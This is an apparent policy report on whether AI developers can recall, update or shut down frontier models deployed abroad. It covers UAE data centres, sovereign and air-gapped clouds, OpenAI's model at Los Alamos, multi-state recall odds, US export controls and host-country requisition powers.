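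Going back to an earlier version need not take as long, provided OpenAI kept both the earlier national version and the earlier base model. Withdrawing the model is no harder than withdrawing any other hosted model. OpenAI could stop the Emirati version and send ministries to the global ChatGPT while it worked on a repair, though the ministries might object to losing the features they had asked for.

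### Ordinary operation

In normal operation, OpenAI keeps nearly all its power over a model that runs in the UAE. It moved UAE customers from GPT-5.2 to newer models in the autumn of 2026, much as it does elsewhere but later. From California, it can close an account, change a filter or stop the service. The host country mostly contributes electricity and a building. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that OpenAI's sovereignty offers do not let countries inspect or modify the underlying systems. That is a fair complaint from a government's point of view, but it is also why OpenAI can still recall a model.

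Two of the limits are practical. OpenAI sees less of what its UAE customers do, and it may have no good substitute running in the country. OpenAI can still act, but these limits make it more likely to act late or to hesitate.

### A dispute with the host

Suppose OpenAI wants to withdraw a model that Emirati ministries rely on because it has found a serious fault, and the government refuses to accept this. OpenAI can stop the service by sending a command, unless the government acts first. The government could order local staff to ignore OpenAI's instructions and cut the site's link to the outside world, but that would also cut the chips off from any login and routing systems that OpenAI runs abroad. The model would still be loaded on the machines, but the service would not work. Skilled engineers could write replacement software, though this would take time and they would first need access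 to the weights.

It is much easier for a government to stop a model that OpenAI wants to keep running than to keep one running that OpenAI wants to stop. The government can send the police to the data centre or turn off its electricity. This is a small gain for safety, because it adds a second party who can halt the model at that site.

The UAE would be more likely to influence a developer with money than with police. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, according to Albergotti. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi involving the government, its investment funds and energy companies (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Even without a threat, a company in that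 position has reasons to let an Emirati ministry keep using a faulty model for a few more weeks.

The UAE also depends on American suppliers, though. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American chips and other technology, and it needs regular deliveries to fill a one-gigawatt site. If it forced OpenAI to keep one model running, it would risk losing access to both later models and chips. If the model has a fault that does modest harm, the most likely outcome is a negotiation that delays the withdrawal somewhat. If the model could help someone attack the UAE's own power grid, the UAE government would presumably want it stopped too.

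### Seizure and war

Police who arrived without warning could disconnect a data centre from the network before OpenAI staff in California sent a command to erase the weights. The weights would still be on the disks, and in the memory of any machines that stayed switched on. Whether anyone could then use them would depend largely on whether they were encrypted and where the keys were kept. If the weights were readable, the government would have a local copy that OpenAI could no longer change or withdraw.

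A government that seized such a site would also have the hardware to run what it had taken. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have the computing power of 253,000 H100s, and 18 H100s have enough memory for the weights of a model the size of Kimi K3:

253,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 14,000 copies

The figure is rough because Epoch AI measures computing speed, not memory, and OpenAI's models may be larger or smaller than Kimi K3. But a seized Stargate site would clearly have far more capacity than a government needs for its own officials.

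The version lag would limit the loss. Someone who seized OpenAI's machines in the UAE in late November 2026 would probably have found GPT-5.6 and older models, although OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 elsewhere. The seized models would become more outdated over time. A developer that worries about seizure therefore has a reason to keep its newest model out of a country, even though customers there get a worse service. A developer that saw a crisis coming could also delete the weights from the site in advance, but this might provoke the confrontation it feared.

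War is a less hypothetical risk. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE, and a third strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon confirmed structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon warned customers to expect a long recovery. Six months later, its services in the region were still disrupted, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In April, Iran's armed forces had released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

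Bombing is mainly a threat to continuity of service, because a drone that destroys a data centre also ends the use of the model there. The danger to recall comes from the disruption around an attack. If a strike cuts the site's network link but leaves the machines running, OpenAI can't tell what they are doing or send them a correction. A service that needs a login check abroad would stop when the link failed. But a government at war might well ask for one that could run without the link, and if OpenAI agreed, it would lose the ability to shut the model down remotely. Fire crews, soldiers and repair teams also pass through a damaged building, and a disk may go missing in the confusion without anyone recording the loss.

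The UAE's response to the attacks could make the weights harder to track. Sources told Reuters that officials now expect to spread the planned five-gigawatt campus over a network of sites, with air defences and some parts underground. The officials were also considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the specifics. Dispersal makes sense for a country that wants its AI to survive a missile attack, but for OpenAI it would mean more buildings that hold its weights, more staff with access to them, and more places to check before it could say that it had deleted a model.

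## Partner-run clouds and disconnected local copies

OpenAI presumably still starts and stops its own models in the UAE. Some governments want American companies to have less control than that, and the big American cloud companies now sell several arrangements that provide this. Meinhardt and colleagues sort these into three kinds: clouds that the American company runs itself, with added controls for the customer; clouds that a local partner runs on the American company's technology; and clouds with no connection to the American company at all. They focus mainly on who can access a customer's data, whereas a recall depends on who can start, stop, update and observe the model.

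### Clouds that the American company runs

In the first kind, the American company owns and operates the machines and adds software that keeps data in the country and limits who can read it. Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud, for example, can keep their encryption keys outside Microsoft's systems and revoke access at any time, which makes their data unreadable to Microsoft. But these keys protect the customer's files, not the model's weights, so Microsoft can still unload a model from its own machines, and the customer cannot load it again.

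The developer can therefore still recall the model, either directly or by instructing the cloud company that works as its contractor, as with Anthropic's models on Amazon's Bedrock. But the developer sees less of how people use the model, because its staff cannot review transcripts that only the customer can decrypt.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a borderline case. Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries but has separated it physically and logically from the rest of its network, and only EU residents operate it. If Amazon wanted to remove a model, it would be instructing its own subsidiaries, but staff in the EU would have to carry out the instruction. They would normally do so unless a European court or government told them not to.

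### Clouds that a local partner runs

France has two partner-run clouds. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence and electronics group Thales, uses Google's cloud technology. Bleu, a joint venture between the telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Both have sought SecNumCloud, France's highest security qualification for cloud services. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the local operator of such a cloud manages administrative access, which is meant to block foreign demands for data, such as those American authorities can make under the US CLOUD Act.

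This protection also makes it harder to recall a model. American staff who cannot get into the machines can neither hand over French records nor delete a model. Google would have to ask S3NS, the French operator, to delete it, and S3NS would decide how quickly to act. A contract may oblige S3NS to comply, but its own engineers would still have to do the work.

How much control the developer keeps over a model in a partner-run cloud depends on where the weights are and how they are held. The cloud could pass its users' requests to a model on the developer's own machines, where the developer could refuse them, although sending data out of the partner's cloud would defeat much of its purpose. The cloud could instead hold the weights in a sealed form that will not run without the developer's permission. Or the partner's administrators could load the weights like any other software, and the partner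 would then have a local copy. Meinhardt and colleagues describe who administers S3NS and Bleu but not which AI models run there, so either cloud might use any of these arrangements.

SAP (2025), a German software company, announced a similar service called OpenAI for Germany, which it planned to launch with OpenAI and Microsoft in 2026. The service is for public employees and will run on SAP's Delos Cloud, which is built on Microsoft's Azure. If Delos's machines hold the weights, a recall would probably require OpenAI to decide on it, Microsoft to adjust the platform, and SAP's staff to delete the files. In OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised "the highest standards of sovereignty", but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI could stop the model without SAP's help.

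If S3NS refused a recall, Google could stop supplying updates, and the S3NS cloud would presumably become outdated and less secure. This gives Google some influence in a dispute that lasts for months, but it is little help in an emergency, such as a model teaching people to break into hospital systems.

### Gemini on the customer's premises

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's cloud software in the customer's building. Deployments range from a single server to hundreds of racks, according to Shirodkar (2025), the Google executive in charge of the product. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first proprietary frontier model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models at the time. Google offers connected and air-gapped versions, and its power to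 recall a model differs greatly between them.

For the connected version, the customer buys a Dell server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, configured exactly as Google specifies, and a Google technician installs the software on site. According to Google Cloud, the model runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which is designed so that the server's owner cannot read its memory. The server must repeatedly prove to Google that the virtual machine is intact, a process called attestation. If attestation stops for more than 30 minutes, the virtual machine and the model shut down. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes these measures as protecting both the model weights and the customer's prompts.

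A ministry that unplugged the cable to keep a recalled model would therefore have it for another half hour. Google could presumably get the same result by refusing the server's checks, though its documentation describes the shutdown as a response to a lost connection, not as a tool for recalls. Google also has a simpler method because, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, it deploys and manages the software, while the customer only looks after the hardware.

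The air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud needs no connection to Google. Customers bring the software in on a hard drive or thumb drive, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, and another Google Cloud guide says they turn AI services on and off from an on-site console. Google supplies the hardware for this version (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). It therefore knows where it first installed each copy, but its public pages describe no way for it to shut one down remotely.

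| Arrangement | Who starts the model | Who can stop it | Who updates it | Who sees how people use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud run by the American company | The company | The company | The company | The company, within limits the customer sets |
| Partner-run cloud with the weights on the partner's machines | The partner | The partner | The partner, with files from the American company | The partner |
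| Connected Gemini | The customer, once Google has installed it | The customer or Google | Google | The customer; Google gets some operating figures |
| Air-gapped Gemini | The customer | The customer | The customer, with files from Google | The customer |

The entries for partner-run clouds follow from the partner's control of administrative access, but a particular contract or technical lock could change them. The list of known problems in Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) implies that connected Gemini sends operating figures to Google's monitoring service. Google might learn from these figures that a server is busy, but not what anyone is asking it.

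An expiry date would make the air-gapped version much easier to recall, because Google could decline to extend it. Neither Google's launch announcement nor its overview of the air-gapped product mentions one, or any procedure for getting a model back. According to the announcement, the platform supports confidential computing, which guards against tampering and leaks. If Google uses this to keep the customer from accessing the weights as well, an agency could run Gemini but not move it to other machines or remove its safeguards. The agency could still ignore a recall, but it would have less to pass on to others.

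Other disconnected clouds may not contain a closed frontier model. Meinhardt and colleagues list Microsoft's Sovereign Private Cloud as a disconnected cloud, but in 2025 Microsoft had no on-premises version of its service for OpenAI models, according to TechTarget. They also mention systems in Malaysia operated by the local technology company DNeX. DNeX announced its partnership with Google Cloud in September 2024, almost a year before Google released Gemini for disconnected sites, so the partnership alone does not show that Malaysia has Gemini. Meinhardt and colleagues also note doubts about whether some of these clouds are truly air-gapped.

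### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-documented case of a closed model running on a disconnected government computer is in the United States. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists design nuclear weapons. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. By August, Venado was running o3 on a classified network for Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

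OpenAI cannot send a command to a computer that has no link to the internet. To remove o3, it would have to ask the laboratory to delete the weights, or send somebody to watch while staff did it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) contains no terms on updates, expiry or removal. In it, OpenAI does promise a careful review of how the laboratories use the model, and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. These researchers could make up for some of the missing usage records by talking to the scientists about what went wrong.

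The laboratory would also have found it hard to give the model up. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Researchers there had already experienced a similar loss when the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to the secure network and several unclassified projects lost access to it. That is one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers for 2026.

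OpenAI's transfer of model weights to Los Alamos shows that a frontier developer will hand its weights to a government under some conditions. But OpenAI is an American company and the US government can already give it orders, so providing a copy to Singapore or France would be a much bigger concession.

### Does any foreign state have a closed model of its own?

Google's product pages and its customers' public statements do not clearly show any foreign state running a closed frontier model without the developer. Singapore is the closest case. Google made air-gapped Gemini generally available in August 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Early adopters included three Singaporean agencies: GovTech, the government's technology agency; HTX, the home-security technology agency; and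 the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), part of the defence ministry.

CSIT had been testing Google's disconnected cloud since 2023. CSIT (2023) stated that it would keep "total operational control" of the data and software, and that the customer itself installs updates, including Google's AI models. If the same terms apply to Gemini, CSIT has a local copy in the full sense. But the statement came nearly two years before Gemini's release on the platform, and the models it refers to were probably much smaller.

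The agencies mostly talked about Gemini in the future tense. Goh Wei Boon, GovTech's chief executive, said it "will allow" the agency to process sensitive data in a data centre under its control, according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*. CSIT and HTX also spoke of future use in Google's announcement. Google Cloud's list of models for the air-gapped product, *Available Generative AI models*, includes only embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. The page may be out of date, because Google announced Gemini 3 for both connected and air-gapped sites in April 2026, according to Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026*.

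The strongest statement that a foreign customer has used on-premises Gemini comes from a company, Samsung SDS of South Korea. Sambi quotes its chief executive, Junhee Lee, telling Google that on-premises Gemini had already improved the firm's manufacturing. Lee does not say whether the firm uses the connected version, which Google can shut down, or the air-gapped one.

Even so, at least one Singaporean agency more likely than not now has a working copy of Gemini that Google cannot switch off. The product has been on sale for more than a year, and CSIT helped Google plan and test it. The lack of proof is also less telling because the customers for disconnected clouds are mostly defence and intelligence agencies, and many of the installations are classified. A second or third state could have a copy without anyone announcing it. The contracts behind S3NS, Bleu, DNeX's systems or Microsoft's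 private cloud could also provide for such a copy, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed their policies since 2025.

Google still chooses who gets a copy. It released Gemini for on-premises use country by country, and Taiwan was not on the first list. A government that doesn't want to depend on such choices can download an open-weight model instead. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a state more control than any closed product, because no vendor can take them back. He also thinks open models have caught up with the frontier, which would leave governments little reason to ask for Gemini. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that a gap remains, at least in attacking computer networks.

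### Repairing a copy by hand

When Google repairs a model on its own servers, its customers get the new version automatically, but air-gapped customers have to bring it in themselves. Someone with internet access downloads the files, copies them to a portable drive and carries the drive into the secure site. Before installing anything, staff there upload the files and check them against a checksum, a short code that reveals damage or alteration. Even for a single air-gapped appliance, staff must first prepare a suitable laptop and move the files to it, according to Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*. Google advertises "zero-touch" updates for the platform as a whole, but at an air-gapped site this can only refer to the steps after someone has brought in the drive.

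None of this is very difficult, and a well-run site could probably finish in a day or two. But the site decides when to start, and a defence agency will often want to test new software before installing it. Getting a customer to delete a model is harder than getting it to install an update, because the customer benefits from an improved model but gains nothing from a deletion unless it agrees that the model is dangerous. It may also have kept the old installation drive, which would let it reinstall the model at any time.

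If sites install updates at different times, several versions remain in use. Suppose some sites run Google's newest release and others run one of the three before it. When Google discovers a fault in the newest release, it has to test whether the other three have it as well. It may also not know which site runs which version.

Local training makes the problem worse. A defence ministry that fine-tuned its own copy on secret documents would not send the documents or the resulting weights to the developer. Only the ministry could redo the training after a repair, which is not the case with the national versions of ChatGPT. The ministry might also have nobody who knew how to look for the fault.

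In its announcement, Google invites customers to run their own customised models alongside Gemini but does not mention retraining Gemini itself. A site can still diverge without retraining. CSIT's deputy chief executive, Loh Chee Kin, said the agency looked forward to building AI agents for national security work. Engineers tend to adjust such agents to how one model version behaves, so a new version can break them. An agency with twenty working agents has a good reason to delay an update, even one that fixes something important.

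Google also receives no usage records from a disconnected site, so it would depend on a defence agency to report any fault that appears only in the agency's work. To describe the fault properly, the agency might have to reveal what it was using the model for. OpenAI avoids this problem at Los Alamos by using researchers who have American security clearances. A foreign defence ministry would probably be slower to clear an American company's staff.

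### Ten states and one recall

Suppose ten states each hold a disconnected copy of the same model. The developer finds a serious fault and asks all ten to stop using it. If each state complies with probability p, and each decides independently, the probability that all ten comply is p multiplied by itself ten times, or p¹⁰:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

If a developer recalls a model from ten states and each is independently 95% likely to comply, there is about a 40% chance that at least one keeps the model running. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to do so. These probabilities are invented, since no developer has publicly tried to recall a model from ten governments.

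Independence is the weakest assumption here, because the states would all be responding to the same request from the same developer. Suppose that nine recalls in ten are uncontroversial, and each state then complies with probability 99%. In the remaining case the states suspect that Washington is behind the recall, and each complies with probability 59%. The average is still 95%:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95

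The probability that all ten comply is now higher than before:

0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.59¹⁰ ≈ 0.81

But when the states share a suspicion, a failed recall tends to involve more of them. The chance that three or more keep the model rises from about 1% with independent decisions to about 8%, and in a contested recall four of the ten refuse on average. The developer then faces a group of governments that can each cite the others' refusals, whereas with independent decisions it would mostly face one stubborn government, which it could negotiate with.

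Each state's decision may also depend on what other states do. If a model is good at breaking into computer networks, a government will not want to delete its copy while a rival keeps one. It cannot easily check whether the rival has deleted its copy, because that copy is disconnected too. One refusal, or even a rumour of one, could therefore lead to several more. But if the fault harmed the holder, for example by leaking each ministry's secrets to the model's users, all ten governments would probably switch the model off the same day, whatever they thought of the developer.

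Whether all ten states need to comply also depends on the fault. If a model flatters its users, a recall that reaches nine of the ten states does nine-tenths of the good it could. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, a single remaining copy may be enough for a disaster, especially if its weights leak. A state can also comply only in part, for example by switching the model off on the day of the request but keeping the weights in case it needs them later.

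## Legal power over a model: the developer's government and the host government

When a developer wants to recall a model from a foreign ministry, two governments may also claim the right to decide. The home state, which has jurisdiction over the developer, mainly gives orders to the company. The host state, where the model runs, can give orders to anyone at the site. For Claude in India, the home state is the United States and the host state is India.

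| Claimant | Stop a model abroad | Keep it running | Change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can do so on machines that it or its contractors operate; elsewhere it depends on a contract | Can do so only while both governments allow it | Can do so on machines that it or its contractors operate |
| Home state | Can order the developer to end supply, but a copy outside the developer's reach keeps working | Has little power at a foreign site | Can make changes a condition of an export licence |
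| Host state | Can close the site or ban the service | Can seize machines and requisition local staff, but may lack keys and logins | Can make changes a condition of doing business in the country |

### Export licences, deemed exports and letters

The American government's main legal tool is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under a 2018 law. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

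American export rules can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. If model weights are a controlled item, Google exports them when it sends a drive containing them to Singapore. If a Singaporean agency then sends the drive to Malaysia, that is a reexport, while giving it to another Singaporean agency is an in-country transfer. Each step may need an American licence.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Under a strict control on weights, a French researcher in San Francisco without permanent residence could need a licence to work on her employer's model. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might bar some of the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

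BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used one for the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally capable model is unaffected.

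A licensing system works best before a transfer. Once a foreign ministry has the weights on its own machines, BIS can penalise an unlawful transfer and forbid the developer to send updates, but neither step removes the ministry's copy.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to a standing control on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added entry 4E091, which covers the weights of the most advanced closed models, to the control list. BIS argued that such models could help people without specialist training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance.

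The entry covered closed weights from training runs of more than 10²⁶ computational operations. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), it excluded all open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exclusion would have loosened the control automatically as open models improved. BIS would have gained little by keeping a closed model from a country that could download a better one.

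The rule also covered some weights produced outside the United States. A foreign company that trained a model above the threshold on advanced chips made with American technology could need an American licence to export it. Fine-tuning did not exempt a model, so a ministry that adapted its copy would still have held a controlled item.

Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. The main exception was for companies headquartered in trusted countries, including 18 American allies and partners such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. These companies could store the weights in most of the world if the site met security standards for its chips, networks and staff. BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence for end users headquartered outside the trusted countries.

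India, Singapore and the UAE were not among the 18 countries. A British cloud company could therefore have hosted a controlled American model at a sufficiently secure site in Abu Dhabi, while an Emirati ministry would probably have been refused the same weights. The rule depended more on who held the weights than on where they were hosted. That is a sensible approach if the aim is to be able to recall the weights, although even a trusted company in France could have received a copy that the developer could not switch off.

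Exporters never had to comply with these requirements, most of which were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* reports that the administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule. BIS said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries.

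Google began selling air-gapped Gemini that August, and three Singaporean agencies were among the early adopters. Gemini's training probably exceeded the threshold, in which case those agencies would have faced a presumption of refusal under the abandoned rule.

The text itself stayed in the regulations for another year and a half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS formally removed most of it, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026. Since then, the control list has had no entry specifically for model weights, and the United States has had no general rule requiring a licence just because an item is a frontier model's weights. A developer that wants to give a friendly government a copy must still consider sanctions, the controls on military and intelligence uses, and the chance that BIS will require a licence by letter.

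### Why weights fit the law better than remote use

Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the actual item of technology. If a developer sends them abroad, a file leaves the country and somebody else receives it. But the weights stay in the United States when an Indian bank uses Claude on servers in Virginia.

BIS had taken the same view of cloud computing for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that a company providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations merely for doing so, since it shipped no goods, software or technology to the user. The company did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The agency's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied this reasoning to software that customers use on a server without downloading it, and concluded that even foreign government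 users needed no licence for encryption software that stayed on an American server.

The 2014 opinion left open one possibility, that there might still be an export of technology. The text that a model returns could qualify. If Claude explains how to break into a power company's network, its answer might be information needed to use a controlled hacking tool. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could cover particular dangerous outputs. The argument is harder to extend to every answer, including recipes and tax advice, unless the government can show that the developer's filters do not reliably stop the dangerous ones.

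A 2011 BIS opinion matters more for data centres abroad. BIS decided that a foreign technician who maintains a cloud company's servers does not receive an export of the customers' files just by doing that work, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. But the technician's access to other controlled software or technology on the servers could still require a licence. If the United States controlled weights again, a developer with machines in Mumbai would have to prevent local staff from reading them or get a licence for those who could. Loading weights onto a machine in Mumbai would also be an export.

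The June 2026 letter went beyond these opinions by requiring a licence for remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the second power to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

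In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless finds the government's case persuasive. She argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern. That is a good argument for controlling weights, but it does not explain why BIS could ignore its own opinions on remote use, which were still on its website in June. A customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to set the letter aside, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's authority.

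Congress has considered giving BIS the power it lacks over remote access. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the House of Representatives passed that bill on 12 January 2026, and it would let BIS extend existing controls to remote access where the use of an item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still pending in June. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

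The bill's supporters are mostly concerned with rented chips. IAPS's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes the gap as letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad that they cannot buy. It criticises the Senate's version for defining cloud services too narrowly. Even the House version would not settle how models are treated, because it covers remote access to items that BIS already controls, and BIS has just taken model weights off its list. BIS would need to list them again or rely on another letter.

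This legal doubt is little help to a customer who has lost access. The penalties are severe, so a developer that receives a letter from its government will usually comply first and leave the argument to the courts. The home state's practical power over a hosted model is therefore greater than its clear legal power. For a local copy, the law on exporting weights is fairly clear, but the home state has less practical power because an order to the developer has no effect on a machine the developer cannot reach.

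### Control through chips and customer lists

The rule that removed the weights entry added new controls on chips. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres, anywhere in the world, that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800:

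12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A customer could run about 42 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 on 760 H100s. The rule is aimed at companies that train or serve large models, and a Chinese firm could still rent enough chips for a small installation.

The rule continues to apply after a chip is sold. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold years later, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it played no part in the original purchase. Data centres that already provide such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That penalty affects future deliveries of chips. BIS guidance from May 2026 had likewise told honest operators that they did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

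The same rule affects who can own a sovereign data centre. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the transactions are reported, so an American cloud company can equip a site in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean one can. BIS wrote the exemption with smuggling in mind, but the exemption also pushes these countries towards having an American operator host models locally, which leaves the developer able to recall them.

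By October 2025 the United States had approved chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, and only after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42, the Emirati company that leads Stargate UAE, was still waiting for approval. It had cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. In its data centres, it uses only hardware from Western countries, bars Chinese nationals from working there, and keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems.

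In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy chips directly, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. The UAE therefore accepted American conditions on investment, suppliers, staff and reporting before one of its companies could own the machines. These conditions protect chips, and to some extent weights, from China, but they don't give a developer any new way to stop a model. G42 also watches for changes in computing use that might mean a customer is training a large model, but the records go to G42.

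Washington also influences who receives new models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for the organisations that get early access to their most capable cybersecurity models. The companies used to choose these organisations themselves. CNBC relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House calls participation voluntary, but a company that has just received an export letter, or seen a competitor receive one, may not feel free to decline.

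For a foreign government, an informal list is in some ways worse than a licensing system, because a government left off the list may never learn why. A licensing rule at least tells applicants which countries qualify and what security they need, as the Diffusion Rule did. The US government's pre-release reviews do not cover open-weight models. Tech Brew reports that a voluntary framework from August 2026 covers only closed, state-of-the-art models, probably because anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights after a review.

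### What a host government can order

Few if any countries have written laws for keeping a model running against its developer's wishes. Governments would have to use emergency powers designed for fuel, factories and telephone networks.

France has some of the broadest requisition powers. Since a reform in 2023, its Defence Code has allowed the cabinet to requisition goods, services and people when activities essential to the life of the nation are threatened. Including people and services matters for AI because a data centre is of little use without engineers. At a partner-run cloud such as S3NS, the engineers are in France and already have administrative access. If the weights were there in usable form, a requisition could probably keep the model running. It would achieve much less at a site that an American developer operates from California, since French law cannot easily make someone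 in San Francisco approve a login.

India has less legal power over a model hosted there than its size suggests. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 lets the government take temporary possession of a telecom service or network in a public emergency. That power probably wouldn't cover a data centre that only runs Claude, though the government could look for another power in existing law or pass a new law.

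A ban on shutting a model down is a different kind of order, because the developer stays in charge of the machines. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act comes close to allowing one. In a serious incident, a minister can direct a company responsible for critical infrastructure to take or refrain from a particular action, and the Act counts data storage and processing as a critical sector. The power is a last resort for when the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself. If hospitals depended on a hosted model and its sudden withdrawal threatened them, a minister could argue that the withdrawal was the incident. A developer with a good safety reason would reply that leaving the model on was more dangerous, and the minister would have to decide which risk was greater, perhaps within hours.

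Some host states can also demand changes to a model. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. A country without such a rule can still make changes a condition of access to its market, though the developer may prefer to leave. After Britain reportedly ordered Apple to give it access to encrypted cloud files, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers in February 2025. A developer can likewise withdraw a model that it hosts itself, but it loses that option once it has handed over a local copy.

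### A site under foreign law

Saudi Arabia has proposed giving up some of these powers to attract data centres. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, which the country's communications regulator published for consultation in April 2025, would let foreign law apply to certain sites in Saudi Arabia. The idea resembles a data embassy, in which a state keeps servers abroad under something like diplomatic protection, as Estonia does in Luxembourg.

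The draft describes three kinds of hub. In a private hub, a foreign government runs a data centre for its own use. In an extended hub, a company operates the site under a foreign state's law. Both operate under an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign state. A virtual hub belongs to a cloud provider whose customers can have their content governed by the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi authorities would help enforce that state's court orders.

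If Anthropic kept Claude's weights in a Saudi extended hub under American law, an American court order to stop the model would apply there, and Saudi officials would have promised not to override it. Anthropic could also withdraw a faulty version without first arguing with a Saudi ministry. But the arrangement would strengthen the American government as well as Anthropic. A Saudi bank using the hub would have no more protection from an American cutoff than if the machines were in Texas.

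The law would also leave the machines in Saudi Arabia, within reach of its police. The government could repeal the law, end an agreement or break its promise in a war. A hub would lower the risk of a seizure because seizing the machines would do more damage to the country's reputation, which matters when the host wants other governments as tenants.

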